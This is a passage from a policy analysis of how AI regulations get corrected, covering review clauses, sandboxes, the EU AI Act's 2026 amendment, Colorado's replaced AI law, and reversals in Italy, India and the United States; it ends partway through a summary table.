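Utah's first deadline came too soon. If a law takes a year to come into force, two years to produce results, and a year each for the review and the vote, its sunset period needs to be at least five years. That is a long time in AI, so legislators may need to amend a law before it expires, as Utah did with its disclosure duty.

The evidence also has to exist when the review begins. Romano would write the criteria into the original law, so everyone knows what to measure. For the bank rules passed after 2008, she suggests asking whether banks became safer and whether small businesses had to pay more for loans. Officials would need to start collecting these figures before the law took effect, because the earlier situation is hard to reconstruct five years later.

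A specific body has to be responsible for the review. Texas has a permanent commission. Romano prefers a new panel of independent experts for each law, with its own budget, possibly from a fee on the industry, and the power to demand information. A new panel can have the right expertise for the subject, but unlike a permanent body, it depends on a future Congress to appoint its members.

Legislators also need a plan for what happens if they make no decision. Under Romano's proposal, the panel's recommendation would go to a vote automatically if the responsible committees failed to act. Texas gives an abolished agency up to a year to wind down. When Section 215 lapsed in 2020, investigators could still use it in cases already open. A single automatic six-month extension would have given the Senate time to vote on the chemical-plant programme, but legislators who know they will get an extension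 may treat the later date as the real deadline.

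## Which other design features help a regulator find and undo an error?

A sunset clause sets a deadline for a decision, but it doesn't produce evidence or let anyone fix a bad rule early. To correct a rule, a regulator needs a way to notice that the rule has failed, something that makes officials respond, the legal power to change it, and a safe way to end the old version. If one of these is missing, the others can be nearly useless. For example, the European Commission noticed that the cookie rule had failed but had no power to replace it on its own.

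In *Adaptive Regulation* (2026), Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, examined how well recent EU laws provide for change. He compared eight digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, on subjects from online platforms and data to computer chips and AI, using fourteen criteria in four groups:

| Group | What he looked for | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A duty to collect data; real-time monitoring; machine-readable formats | Most laws require some data, but only one comes close to real-time monitoring |
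| Triggers | Defined indicators; a review timetable; whether action is compulsory | Nearly all have a timetable, but only two define indicators |
| Adaptation | The procedure for changes; what the Commission can change alone; which parts can change; whether changes can tighten and loosen | Legislators can revisit almost anything, but the Commission alone can change mostly details |
| Learning | A body that proposes changes; who can start a revision; public input; impact assessments | Only the Commission can start a revision |

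These criteria describe the text of a law, and a law could meet all fourteen without anyone correcting it. The Data Retention Directive had a review clause, but the EU hadn't amended it by the time the court struck it down. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning that its scores cover what governments have written down, not what they have achieved. Schrepel's list is therefore more useful as an inventory of tools than as a measure of how fast the EU corrects itself.

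### Noticing that a rule has failed

The Digital Services Act, which covers online content, is the law that comes closest to real-time monitoring. According to Schrepel, it gives regulators direct electronic access to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Platforms must also report their decisions to restrict users in machine-readable form, so a program can sort and count them, whereas an official has to read each written report. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025), a shorter article on the same audit, counts machine-readable reporting in two of the eight laws, but the full article finds a serious version only in the Digital Services Act.

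It matters more what the data measure than how fast they arrive. Many of the reporting duties in the audit concern whether companies obey the law, but a regulator could have perfect data on compliance with a useless rule. The Digital Markets Act, for instance, is meant to open markets that a few large platforms dominate, and it requires the Commission to monitor whether those platforms comply. Schrepel also wants officials to track how many new companies enter each market, which is much closer to the law's purpose.

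Fast data help mainly when harm is fast. They would have revealed little about Britain's mortgage test, for example, while interest rates stayed low.

Schrepel concedes that over-restrictive errors would remain hard to monitor. He suggests comparing countries with stricter and looser rules, and asking entrepreneurs and investors which projects they abandoned because of regulation. Such surveys would provide some evidence, although a founder whose project failed for other reasons may blame the law. Rules that prevent harm in advance also lead to fewer court cases, which leaves less of a record of what companies did and which remedies worked.

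Incident reports help regulators find some of the over-permissive errors. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, some of these reports go directly to the AI Office, the Commission's department for supervising AI, including those on many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office must promptly pass the reports on to the national authority. Collecting reports in one place should make it easier to spot the same failure in several countries.

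But a company can report an incident only if somebody realises the AI system contributed to it. A count of incidents also means little unless the regulator knows how often people used the system. Ten failures would be alarming in a hundred uses but might be excellent in a hundred million. The amendment may make such comparisons harder, because it removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for companies' monitoring plans. The Commission will instead publish a voluntary one, which gives companies more flexibility but may leave regulators with data in many formats.

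### Making somebody respond

A review clause puts a rule back on the agenda without anyone having to admit that it failed. Most of the eight laws require a review every three to five years, though the first review of the Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products, isn't due until 2030. The AI Act has several timetables, set out in the European Commission's *Article 112*:

| Due | What the Commission must review |
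|---|---|
| Every year | The lists of high-risk uses and banned practices |
| By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to add new areas to the high-risk list; transparency rules; supervision |
| By 2 August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| By 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole |
| By 2 August 2031 | Enforcement |

Companies that provide AI for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, have extra duties. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, but left the review dates unchanged. The first four-yearly evaluation is therefore due eight months after the duties begin for hiring systems, and on the same day they begin for medical devices.

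Most systems already on the market by those dates will also be exempt until their design changes significantly, so the Commission will have even less evidence to review. It will have more evidence on general-purpose models, whose rules have applied since August 2025. But the high-risk rules have the same problem as Utah's AI law, whose first deadline arrived before there were results.

Even a well-timed review may lead to nothing. Congress received a critical report on its sex-trafficking law, FOSTA, and did not change it. Schrepel counts six laws in which phrases such as "where appropriate" let the Commission decide whether to act. His shorter article cites Article 112(10) of the AI Act as an example because the Commission "may" propose amendments in response to new technology. The official wording is slightly stronger ("shall, if necessary, submit appropriate proposals"), but the Commission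 still decides when a proposal is necessary, so the error hardly affects his argument.

Schrepel would require every review to end in either a specific proposal for change or a reasoned defence of the existing rule. A lazy regulator could still change nothing, but critics would have a written argument to attack.

He would also have some reviews start automatically when an indicator crosses a threshold, such as a set number of harmful incidents or compliance costs above a certain share of small firms' revenue. The Chips Act already requires yearly figures on private investment and several other measures, but no figure triggers a review of the law.

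Automatic triggers stop officials from ignoring bad news, but they also produce false alarms. Suppose a law has 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance per year of crossing its threshold by accident. At least one false alarm will occur in 64% of years (1 − 0.95²⁰). Officials who get a false alarm most years will probably stop taking the alarms seriously. Companies that want a rule reopened would also have a reason to exaggerate their compliance costs.

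Another problem is that only the Commission can start a revision of any of the eight laws. The AI Act gives other bodies more say than most of these laws do. The AI Board, which represents the member states, can recommend changes to the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, and an advisory forum can submit opinions, but neither can make the Commission act. Schrepel calls the Commission's sole power to start revisions a single point of failure, and suggests letting a group of member states with at least 35% of the EU's population demand a review.

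The Commission's monopoly comes largely from the EU treaties, which generally let only the Commission propose legislation, so a single digital law couldn't abolish it. But a law could let others demand a review and a prompt answer. The 2026 amendment gives national authorities a similar right over enforcement, though not when they think the rule itself is wrong. An authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision has broken the Act can ask the AI Office to look into the case. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why.

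### Does AI change too fast for yearly reviews?

Schrepel thinks even yearly reviews are far too slow for AI. One way to examine this is to compare review intervals with a measure of AI progress. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported that the time horizons of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

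At that pace, about 3.3 doublings (12 ÷ 3.6) occur between yearly reviews, which is roughly a tenfold increase. If the trend lasts four years, about 13.3 doublings occur between reviews held every four years, an increase of about 10,000 times.

These numbers do not show that any rule is wrong. A law that requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine still serves its purpose when the machine can complete longer tasks. A rule based on the amount of computing power used to train a model is more vulnerable, because developers may find ways to build equally capable models with less. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, so they provide little evidence of whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly. And a rule can be wrong from the start, even without technical progress.

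It is more useful to ask whether progress has broken an assumption behind the rule. The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act assigned systems to risk levels by purpose. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could discuss a diagnosis, write a story or produce computer code, so it had no single purpose on which to base a risk level. The European Parliament responded with a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

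Schrepel argues that this correction succeeded only because the EU had not yet adopted the Act. That seems too strong, since legislators can amend a law after adopting it, as they did in 2026. But a later correction would have required another legislative procedure, and companies would meanwhile have had to apply categories that no longer made sense.

If legislators wrote down the assumptions behind each rule, officials would know which developments should prompt an early review. Legislators couldn't list every assumption, because people tend not to notice the ones they all share, so officials would still need the regular reviews to catch the rest.

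### What the Commission can change by itself

Once a review has found a fault, the speed of the correction depends on who can change the text. The Commission can amend some parts of the AI Act by adopting a delegated act. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments meet, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

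The Commission can use this power to change the high-risk list and the computing threshold at which general-purpose models face extra duties. It cannot change the definition of an AI system or the list of banned practices. A yearly review of the bans can therefore lead only to a proposal, which takes effect only if Parliament and the Council pass it.

Article 7 lets the Commission correct mistakes in both directions, by using delegated acts to add uses to the high-risk list or remove them. Paragraph 3, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, allows removal if the system no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and removing it doesn't reduce the overall level of protection under EU law. Schrepel incorrectly claims in the shorter article that the Commission can only add uses, but doesn't repeat the claim in the full article.

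The Commission would probably still find it easier to correct an over-permissive list than an over-restrictive one. To add a use, it has to show that the use is at least as risky as those already listed, but to remove one it has to show that hardly any risk remains and that nobody will be less protected overall. The words "no longer" also fit a system that has become safer more naturally than one that legislators should never have listed.

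The Commission's power to add uses is also limited to areas that the Act already names, such as employment and education. If AI caused serious harm in an area that legislators had overlooked, they would have to amend the Act.

One criterion the Commission must consider when changing the list is whether the outcome of using a system is "easily corrigible or reversible", which was also Collingridge's concern. Harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

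The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts on the high-risk list lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under an ordinary sunset clause, the power would expire unless it was renewed. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time. This would prevent further mistakes, but delegated acts already in force would remain valid, including any mistaken ones.

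### Sandboxes and waivers

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a new product under relaxed rules. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* describes the version in the AI Act. A company that hasn't yet put its system on the market agrees on a testing plan with a national authority. If the company follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it won't be fined for breaking the Act during the trial, but it remains liable if the test harms somebody. Critics fear this liability will deter companies from taking part.

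The AI Act's sandboxes mainly relax the penalties, while the rules still apply. A temporary waiver, which Utah's learning laboratory can grant, goes further by exempting a company from a particular requirement. A regulator can learn from a sandbox that a rule is confusing or expensive to follow, but has to lift the rule for somebody to find out what happens without it.

A waiver makes a poor experiment if companies volunteer for it, because the ones that apply may be unusually careful, or unusually desperate to escape the rule. The SEC avoided this problem in its trading pilots by choosing the companies itself and keeping a control group.

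The usual evidence for sandboxes comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which runs one for financial technology. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) reports that companies that completed testing there attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and that the sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. But the authority chose which companies to admit, and those companies might have attracted more investment anyway. Neither figure shows whether the authority found and fixed any bad rules.

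Under the AI Act, testing can lead to correction because national authorities must send the AI Office annual reports on incidents and lessons learned. They have had little to report so far. The Regulatory Review counted one member state with an operating AI sandbox in May 2026, when negotiators agreed to extend the deadline for opening them.

That count may already have been out of date. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites August 2025 figures showing that only Spain had a working sandbox, while five countries were setting one up, four intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans. But the Future of Life Institute had described Denmark's sandbox as operational in May 2025, so the total may depend on what counts as a sandbox under the Act. Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems.

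More countries may have opened sandboxes since then, but they have less reason to hurry because the 2026 amendment moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The amendment also allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for systems under its supervision.

More sandboxes won't help much if nobody has time to run them properly. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank warning, based on financial technology, that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. Small companies can use the AI Act's sandboxes for free, but they may not have the lawyers to complete the application.

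Waivers are particularly useful when a sensible rule doesn't suit a new technology. With the warning-triangle rule, for example, a regulator could let a few driverless trucks use flashing lights instead and compare the accident rates. But waivers can also keep a bad rule in place, because the companies that complain most about it are often the first to get a waiver and may then stop complaining. A regulator can reduce this risk by publishing the results of each waiver and setting a date to decide whether to extend it to everyone.

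### Phasing rules in and switching them off

Legislators can limit the damage from a mistake by introducing a law in stages. The AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models that August, with the main high-risk duties still to come. The preamble to the 2026 amendment states that experience with the early parts can inform the later ones. Early experience can reveal general problems, such as understaffed authorities, but officials learn little about regulating hiring software from a year of banning certain practices.

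Delays also have drawbacks. People wait longer for protection, and companies that prepared on time may have spent money earlier than necessary. If legislators postpone a law repeatedly, companies will learn not to prepare.

The fastest way to stop the effects of a rule already in force is to suspend it. China's securities regulator suspended its circuit breaker overnight. The AI Act gives the Commission no general power to suspend a duty that is causing trouble. When the technical standards for high-risk systems ran late, Parliament and the Council had to pass the 2026 amendment to postpone the duties. The amendment came into force six days before the duties would have begun.

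A standing power of suspension would have made that easier, but a government could abuse it to suspend a law it couldn't persuade the legislature to repeal. A strict time limit would help prevent this, as would requiring the government to publish its reasons and propose a permanent fix before the suspension ends. The rule would come back into force unless there was a new decision.

The AI Office has much stronger powers over individual systems. It can order a company to withdraw or recall an AI system after notifying the national authority. It can also end an investigation by making a company's promises legally binding, then reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its promises, or the information it supplied was wrong or incomplete. The power to reopen builds correction into the decision, but it applies only to that company's case and doesn't change the general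 rule.

### The costs of easy change

Schrepel argues that rules can change without undermining legal certainty, which lets companies know what the law will require of them next year. Loss of that certainty is the main objection to rules that officials can easily change. The EU's Court of Justice has held that people must be able "to know precisely the extent of the obligations imposed on them", and Schrepel thinks a regulator can satisfy this by announcing in advance when it will review a rule, what would lead to a change and how the change would happen. He compares this to traffic lights in Amsterdam that vary their timing in response to waiting cyclists without confusing anyone about what to do.

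The comparison leaves out the cost of adapting. A cyclist loses a few seconds when a light changes, while a company may have to redesign a product when a rule changes. Suppose a flawed rule costs an industry €4 million a year, and switching to a better rule costs €10 million once. The correction pays off only if the better rule lasts more than two and a half years. If regulators replaced it after one year, the industry would have been better off keeping the flawed rule, however clearly they had announced each change.

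Schrepel is right that outdated rules have costs too, and that small companies suffer most from unnecessary duties. But small companies also find it hardest to keep up with new duties. Most of the cost comes from changing a rule rather than reviewing it, so a regulator can review a rule every year and change it only when the benefit clearly exceeds the cost of switching.

Making rules easy to change also helps whoever has the most influence over the regulator, as Wagner and colleagues feared after studying American rules. A bank or a technology company can pay people to follow every technical revision, but hardly anyone else can. Sandboxes and waivers carry a similar risk, because officials choose which companies to admit and then work closely with them for months.

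The fear of capture can make people resist even sensible corrections. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser describe how civil society groups that had fought for the AI Act objected when the Commission announced that it would revise the law, because they worried that American pressure would undo protections they had won. Their fear was reasonable, since nobody can reopen one flawed article and guarantee that the others won't be weakened. But if supporters of a law oppose every revision for this reason, its mistakes will last longer.

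As a safeguard, Schrepel proposes a public log of every change, recording what triggered it, who gave advice, what effects officials expected and why they made the decision. Companies could still lobby, but journalists and rival groups could see whose advice the regulator had followed and check later whether the expected benefits had arrived.

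## How quickly have AI rules been corrected so far?

Nobody keeps such a log for AI rules, so observers have to infer from official texts and dates why each rule changed. The rule may have been a mistake, its opponents may have lobbied well, a new government may have wanted something else, or several of these may be true at once.

### The gap in the EU's first draft

The AI Act's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose AI models. The EU added them before it adopted the Act, but according to Schrepel, it was lucky that ChatGPT exposed the gap in time.

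Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, sees successful adaptation instead. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. He points out that the institute and others warned about the gap in a public consultation in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. In November 2021, Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. France pressed the idea in 2022, and by the end of that year the member states had agreed on some duties for providers. ChatGPT then made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". The Parliament proposed a tiered set of rules in June 2023, and it and the member states agreed on a final version that December.

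Uuk has a stake in this history because his employer gave the warning and he helped shape the rules, but his dates better show when people found the flaw. By his account, detection took 4 months and the decision took 28. The new duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, five years after the warnings.

The legislators did adapt, but they were also lucky to be still working on the law when the pressure came. Their slowness helped, because a body that had adopted the 2021 draft within six months would have written the flaw into law. A draft binds nobody, so strictly speaking the EU successfully avoided an error here rather than correcting a decision.

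Uuk's better evidence for adaptation is the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how providers can meet their duties. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting it. The code is easy to change partly because nobody has to sign it, and the EU can update it without reopening the law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

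A code also can't fix the Act's own categories. Schrepel cites work suggesting that AI agents may strain them again, because an agent can go beyond the purpose its developer intended. This time, the EU would have to amend a law it has already adopted.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's first amendment to the Act came from the Digital Omnibus, the package in which the Commission also tried to fix the cookie rules. The Commission proposed the AI part on 19 November 2025, and the Parliament and Council signed it on 8 July 2026. It came into force on 27 July, three days after publication, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text, European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), loosened some rules and tightened others:

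| Subject | Act as adopted in 2024 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
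| Systems in high-risk areas that the provider judges not to be risky | Provider must register them | Provider must still register them, with less information |
| "Nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission explained the delay by saying that the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were not ready, and that many countries had been slow to appoint the authorities and testing bodies the Act relies on. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* notes that the Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023. The Commission expected companies to face much higher costs if the duties began before the standards existed.

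The Commission's three consultations in the spring and summer of 2025 drew 718 responses, all submitted by 20 July. If those responses count as the first credible evidence of error, detection took 13 months from the Act's adoption in June 2024. The decision took almost 12 more months, and unwinding took 19 days.

The original timetable looks like a mistake. Even someone who fully supports the high-risk duties could accept that companies shouldn't have to meet them before anyone has explained how. But this is evidence about preparation, not about whether the duties would protect people or what they would cost once the standards were ready.

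The Commission skipped a formal impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million, and expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights because the same systems would face the same requirements. That expectation is hard to accept, since the requirements would apply later. Someone rejected by a biased hiring system in early 2027 would have had more protection under the old dates.

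Amnesty International saw the package as disguised deregulation. Its analysis, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, calls the proposals an unprecedented rollback of digital protections for the benefit of business and points to lobbying by large technology companies. Amazon alone spends €7 million a year on lobbying. Such spending is evidence that a company tried to influence the law, but not that it succeeded. The missing standards were a real problem regardless of who complained about them.

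Amnesty's objection to the exemption for systems already on the market is stronger. If a single unit is lawfully sold before the duties begin, every later unit of the same design is exempt. Hiring systems that reach the market during the 16-month postponement may therefore escape the rules for years afterwards.

Legislators also rejected some of the Commission's proposals to loosen the rules. The Commission had wanted to abolish registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, but the final law keeps it. Without registration, outsiders would have had no list of the companies that had exempted themselves. The Commission had also wanted the high-risk duties to begin when the standards were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. Legislators made those dates fixed instead. Companies can now plan, but if the standards are late again, the EU will need another amendment.

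Of the loosened rules in the table, the literacy duty is the only one that companies already had to follow, starting in February 2025. The amendment cites stakeholders' experience and data showing that the duty was a burden, particularly for small firms, but no evidence on whether employees had learned more about AI, which was the purpose of the rule.

Schrepel had criticised the idea of a delay before the Commission proposed one. In *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), he argued that the real choice was between a rigid law and one that can adapt. A paused law is still rigid, and companies will face much the same duties for high-risk systems in 2027 as they would have in 2026.

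### The ban on nudification apps

The nudification ban corrected rules that were too permissive. It covers systems designed to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. It also covers other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce such material, if the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A provider must also act when people get around its safeguards.

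The Commission's proposal had not included a ban on AI nudification tools. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, produced thousands of fake nude images of real people, including children, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The European Parliament then added a ban to its version of the amendment, which it passed by 569 votes to 45. The decision came about six months after the Grok scandal, and the ban began to apply five months later. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms the start date.

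Detection is harder to date. If the scandal was the first credible evidence, detection took about 19 months from the Act's adoption. But in September 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, police in the Spanish town of Almendralejo were investigating fake nude images of more than 20 local girls, so legislators could have banned the apps from the start. As with general-purpose models, the EU had early warning but responded only after a scandal or a hit product.

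The correction may also be incomplete. A week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it.

### Is the AI Act too heavy to adjust?

In *A question of style?*, Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026) describe the EU's AI regulations as "guardrails", broad rules that try to anticipate harms, and those of American states as "leashes", narrower rules that legislators apply when they see a specific danger. Trein says in the University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* that adjusting the EU's AI Act in response to evidence "has already proven harder than repealing parts of it".

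The Omnibus amended the Act, so the press release overstates the change when it claims that a 2026 law has already "replaced" it. The EU took the amendment from proposal to signature in under eight months and used it to add a prohibition, so the Act can clearly be tightened as well as loosened. But the changes partly fit Trein's description. The Omnibus mostly postponed or trimmed duties, and the EU added the prohibition only after a public scandal. The EU could not have redesigned any high-risk duty based on how it worked in practice, because none had taken effect.

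The comparison with the United States depends on whether states learn from their laws. A state can try a rule and others can copy it if it works, but the rule has to stay in force long enough for anyone to see the results.

### Colorado's law never took effect

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024. Companies that built or used AI for important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the system's impact and run a risk-management programme. Its history is short:

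| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs the law, due to start on 1 February 2026 |
| 28 August 2025 | Polis signs a delay to 30 June 2026 |
| 27 April 2026 | A federal court suspends enforcement |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs a replacement |
| 1 January 2027 | Duties under the replacement begin |

Polis signed the law "with reservations" and asked for changes before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). A week later, in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), business groups warned that the law would harm companies large and small. In June, Polis joined the attorney general and the law's main sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, in publicly promising to revise it.

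Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law with Further Changes Anticipated* reports that legislators then failed to agree on the substance of the changes in either the regular 2025 session or a special session that August. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) explains that Polis was worried about the cost to businesses and to state and local government. The legislature could agree only to delay the law, and Plural's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) shows that the bill to do so went from introduction to signature in three days.

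President Trump then attacked state AI laws in a December 2025 executive order, which named only Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, arguing that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. xAI, the Justice Department, and Colorado's attorney general together asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines. The resulting order protected companies from penalties until after the court had ruled on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

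The replacement was introduced on 1 May and signed 13 days later, after votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Legislators had reason to hurry because the session was ending and the old law was due to take effect in June.

The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. Discrimination remains illegal under older laws. A company must now tell people when it uses an automated system that materially influences such a decision. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days, and they can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

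A working group had published its draft of the replacement in March, so neither the Justice Department's intervention nor the court order can explain the main design. Loring and Ramsden (2026), in *The Regulatory Tide Goes Out*, point out that the draft was also wider than the old law in one respect, since it covered ordinary scoring and ranking software that many companies had assumed was exempt. The change was therefore not simply a retreat under federal pressure, although the December order may still have influenced the group.

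Rodriguez sponsored both laws, which is some evidence of a real correction. At the signing, he called the first one "pretty aggressive" and said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). That is close to an admission of error by someone who still shares the original aim. He may also have accepted a weaker law because he expected to lose the stronger one.

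The three clocks don't work well here. Detection took no time if forecasts count as evidence, because the governor had doubts on the day he signed Colorado's 2024 law. The decision then took two years. If only evidence from practice counts, detection never happened, since Zweifel-Keegan (2026) observes in *A view from DC* that the state never implemented the law. Nobody knows how much it would have cost a school district or how many biased decisions it would have prevented. Other states can't learn much from it except that such a law is hard to keep in place.

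The argument has already restarted over the draft rules for the new law, which Attorney General Phil Weiser's department published in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final, and complained that the department had published no figures on their cost. The complaint is fair, although opponents of the 2024 law also made their case without measured costs. Meanwhile, the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

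### Italy and India

Regulators can act much faster than legislatures. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training its models on that data and didn't check users' ages. On 11 April it listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI made enough of them for the service to return on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

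Italy's data protection authority lifted its block on ChatGPT after OpenAI added a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age. These changes met part of what the authority had asked for, and it never called the block a mistake, so lifting it looks more like the planned end of a temporary measure than a correction. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million over the same issues, and OpenAI said it would appeal. In January 2025 the authority ordered a similar block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

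The block did allow a rare measurement of an AI rule in force. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools to get around the block. This suggests that the block disrupted work only briefly, partly because people evaded it. There is no sign that the finding influenced the authority, which had already set its conditions.

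India reversed itself in half the time. On 1 March 2024, its technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to the public. A week earlier, a minister had accused Google's Gemini of breaking Indian law with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The advisory dismayed start-up founders and investors. On 4 March the minister said it was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups, and the ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March.

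The new advisory dropped the permission requirement. It asked platforms to label unreliable models as such and to mark synthetic content that could be used to deceive people. If the minister's clarification marks when the ministry noticed the problem, detection took 3 days, the decision took 11, and unwinding took no time.

India changed its advisory in response to lobbying, but the change was probably also a correction. The first version didn't say who would test the models, by what standard or how quickly, and lawyers doubted that it was binding. These faults were clear without data on the advisory's effects. Even a supporter of requiring government approval for AI models could have agreed that the advisory was a bad way to introduce the requirement.

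### Two American reversals

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among other things made developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests to the government. The Republican Party promised in July 2024 to repeal it, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and just under 15 months after Biden signed it.

This resulted from a change of government, not a finding of error. The party had announced the decision before it took office and didn't wait for an evaluation. A new order three days later required officials to review everything done under the old one, but it didn't replace the reporting duty.

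The old rules on the government's own use of AI lasted a little longer. As Loring and Ramsden explain, the second order led the White House budget office to reissue its guidance on how agencies use and buy AI, with more emphasis on innovation. The new guidance appeared on 3 April, so replacing the old rules took about ten weeks. It still required agencies to have a chief AI officer and to test "high-impact" systems before using them. When a government with different aims keeps part of its predecessor's policy, it probably finds that part useful.

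The "diffusion" rule on exports of advanced AI chips lasted an even shorter time. The Commerce Department issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could import, and China and other countries under arms embargoes stayed almost completely shut out. The limits were meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries.

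On 13 May, 120 days after issuing the rule, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Companies were due to start complying with most of it on 15 May. The public comment period was due to close that same day, so the department decided before it had received all the comments.

Officials argued that the rule would burden American companies and insult friendly countries by placing them in the second group. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, and governments such as Poland's had criticized the rule from the start. Someone who wanted to keep chips out of China might have agreed that limiting sales to Poland was a clumsy way to do it. The withdrawal may have corrected a real fault, but the new administration had many other reasons for it.

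No comparable system replaced the rule at the time. The department promised a replacement and, the same day, issued guidance warning companies about Huawei's AI chips, letting Chinese firms train models on American chips, and signs of smuggling. The older export controls stayed in force, and the administration negotiated large chip sales directly with Gulf governments.

### Reasons for the changes

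The nine changes took between two weeks and nearly three years:

| What changed | Time taken | Main grounds | Was the rule in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for general-purpose models in the EU draft | 2 years 8 months | Early warnings, then ChatGPT | No, still a draft |
| Start of the EU's high-risk duties | 2 years 1 month | Missing standards and authorities; business pressure | No |
| EU literacy duty | 2 years 1 month | Complaints about the burden | Yes, for almost 18 months |
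| No EU ban on nudification apps | 2 years 6 months | Public scandal over real harm | There was no rule |
| Colorado's 2024 law | 2 years | Expected costs; federal pressure | No |
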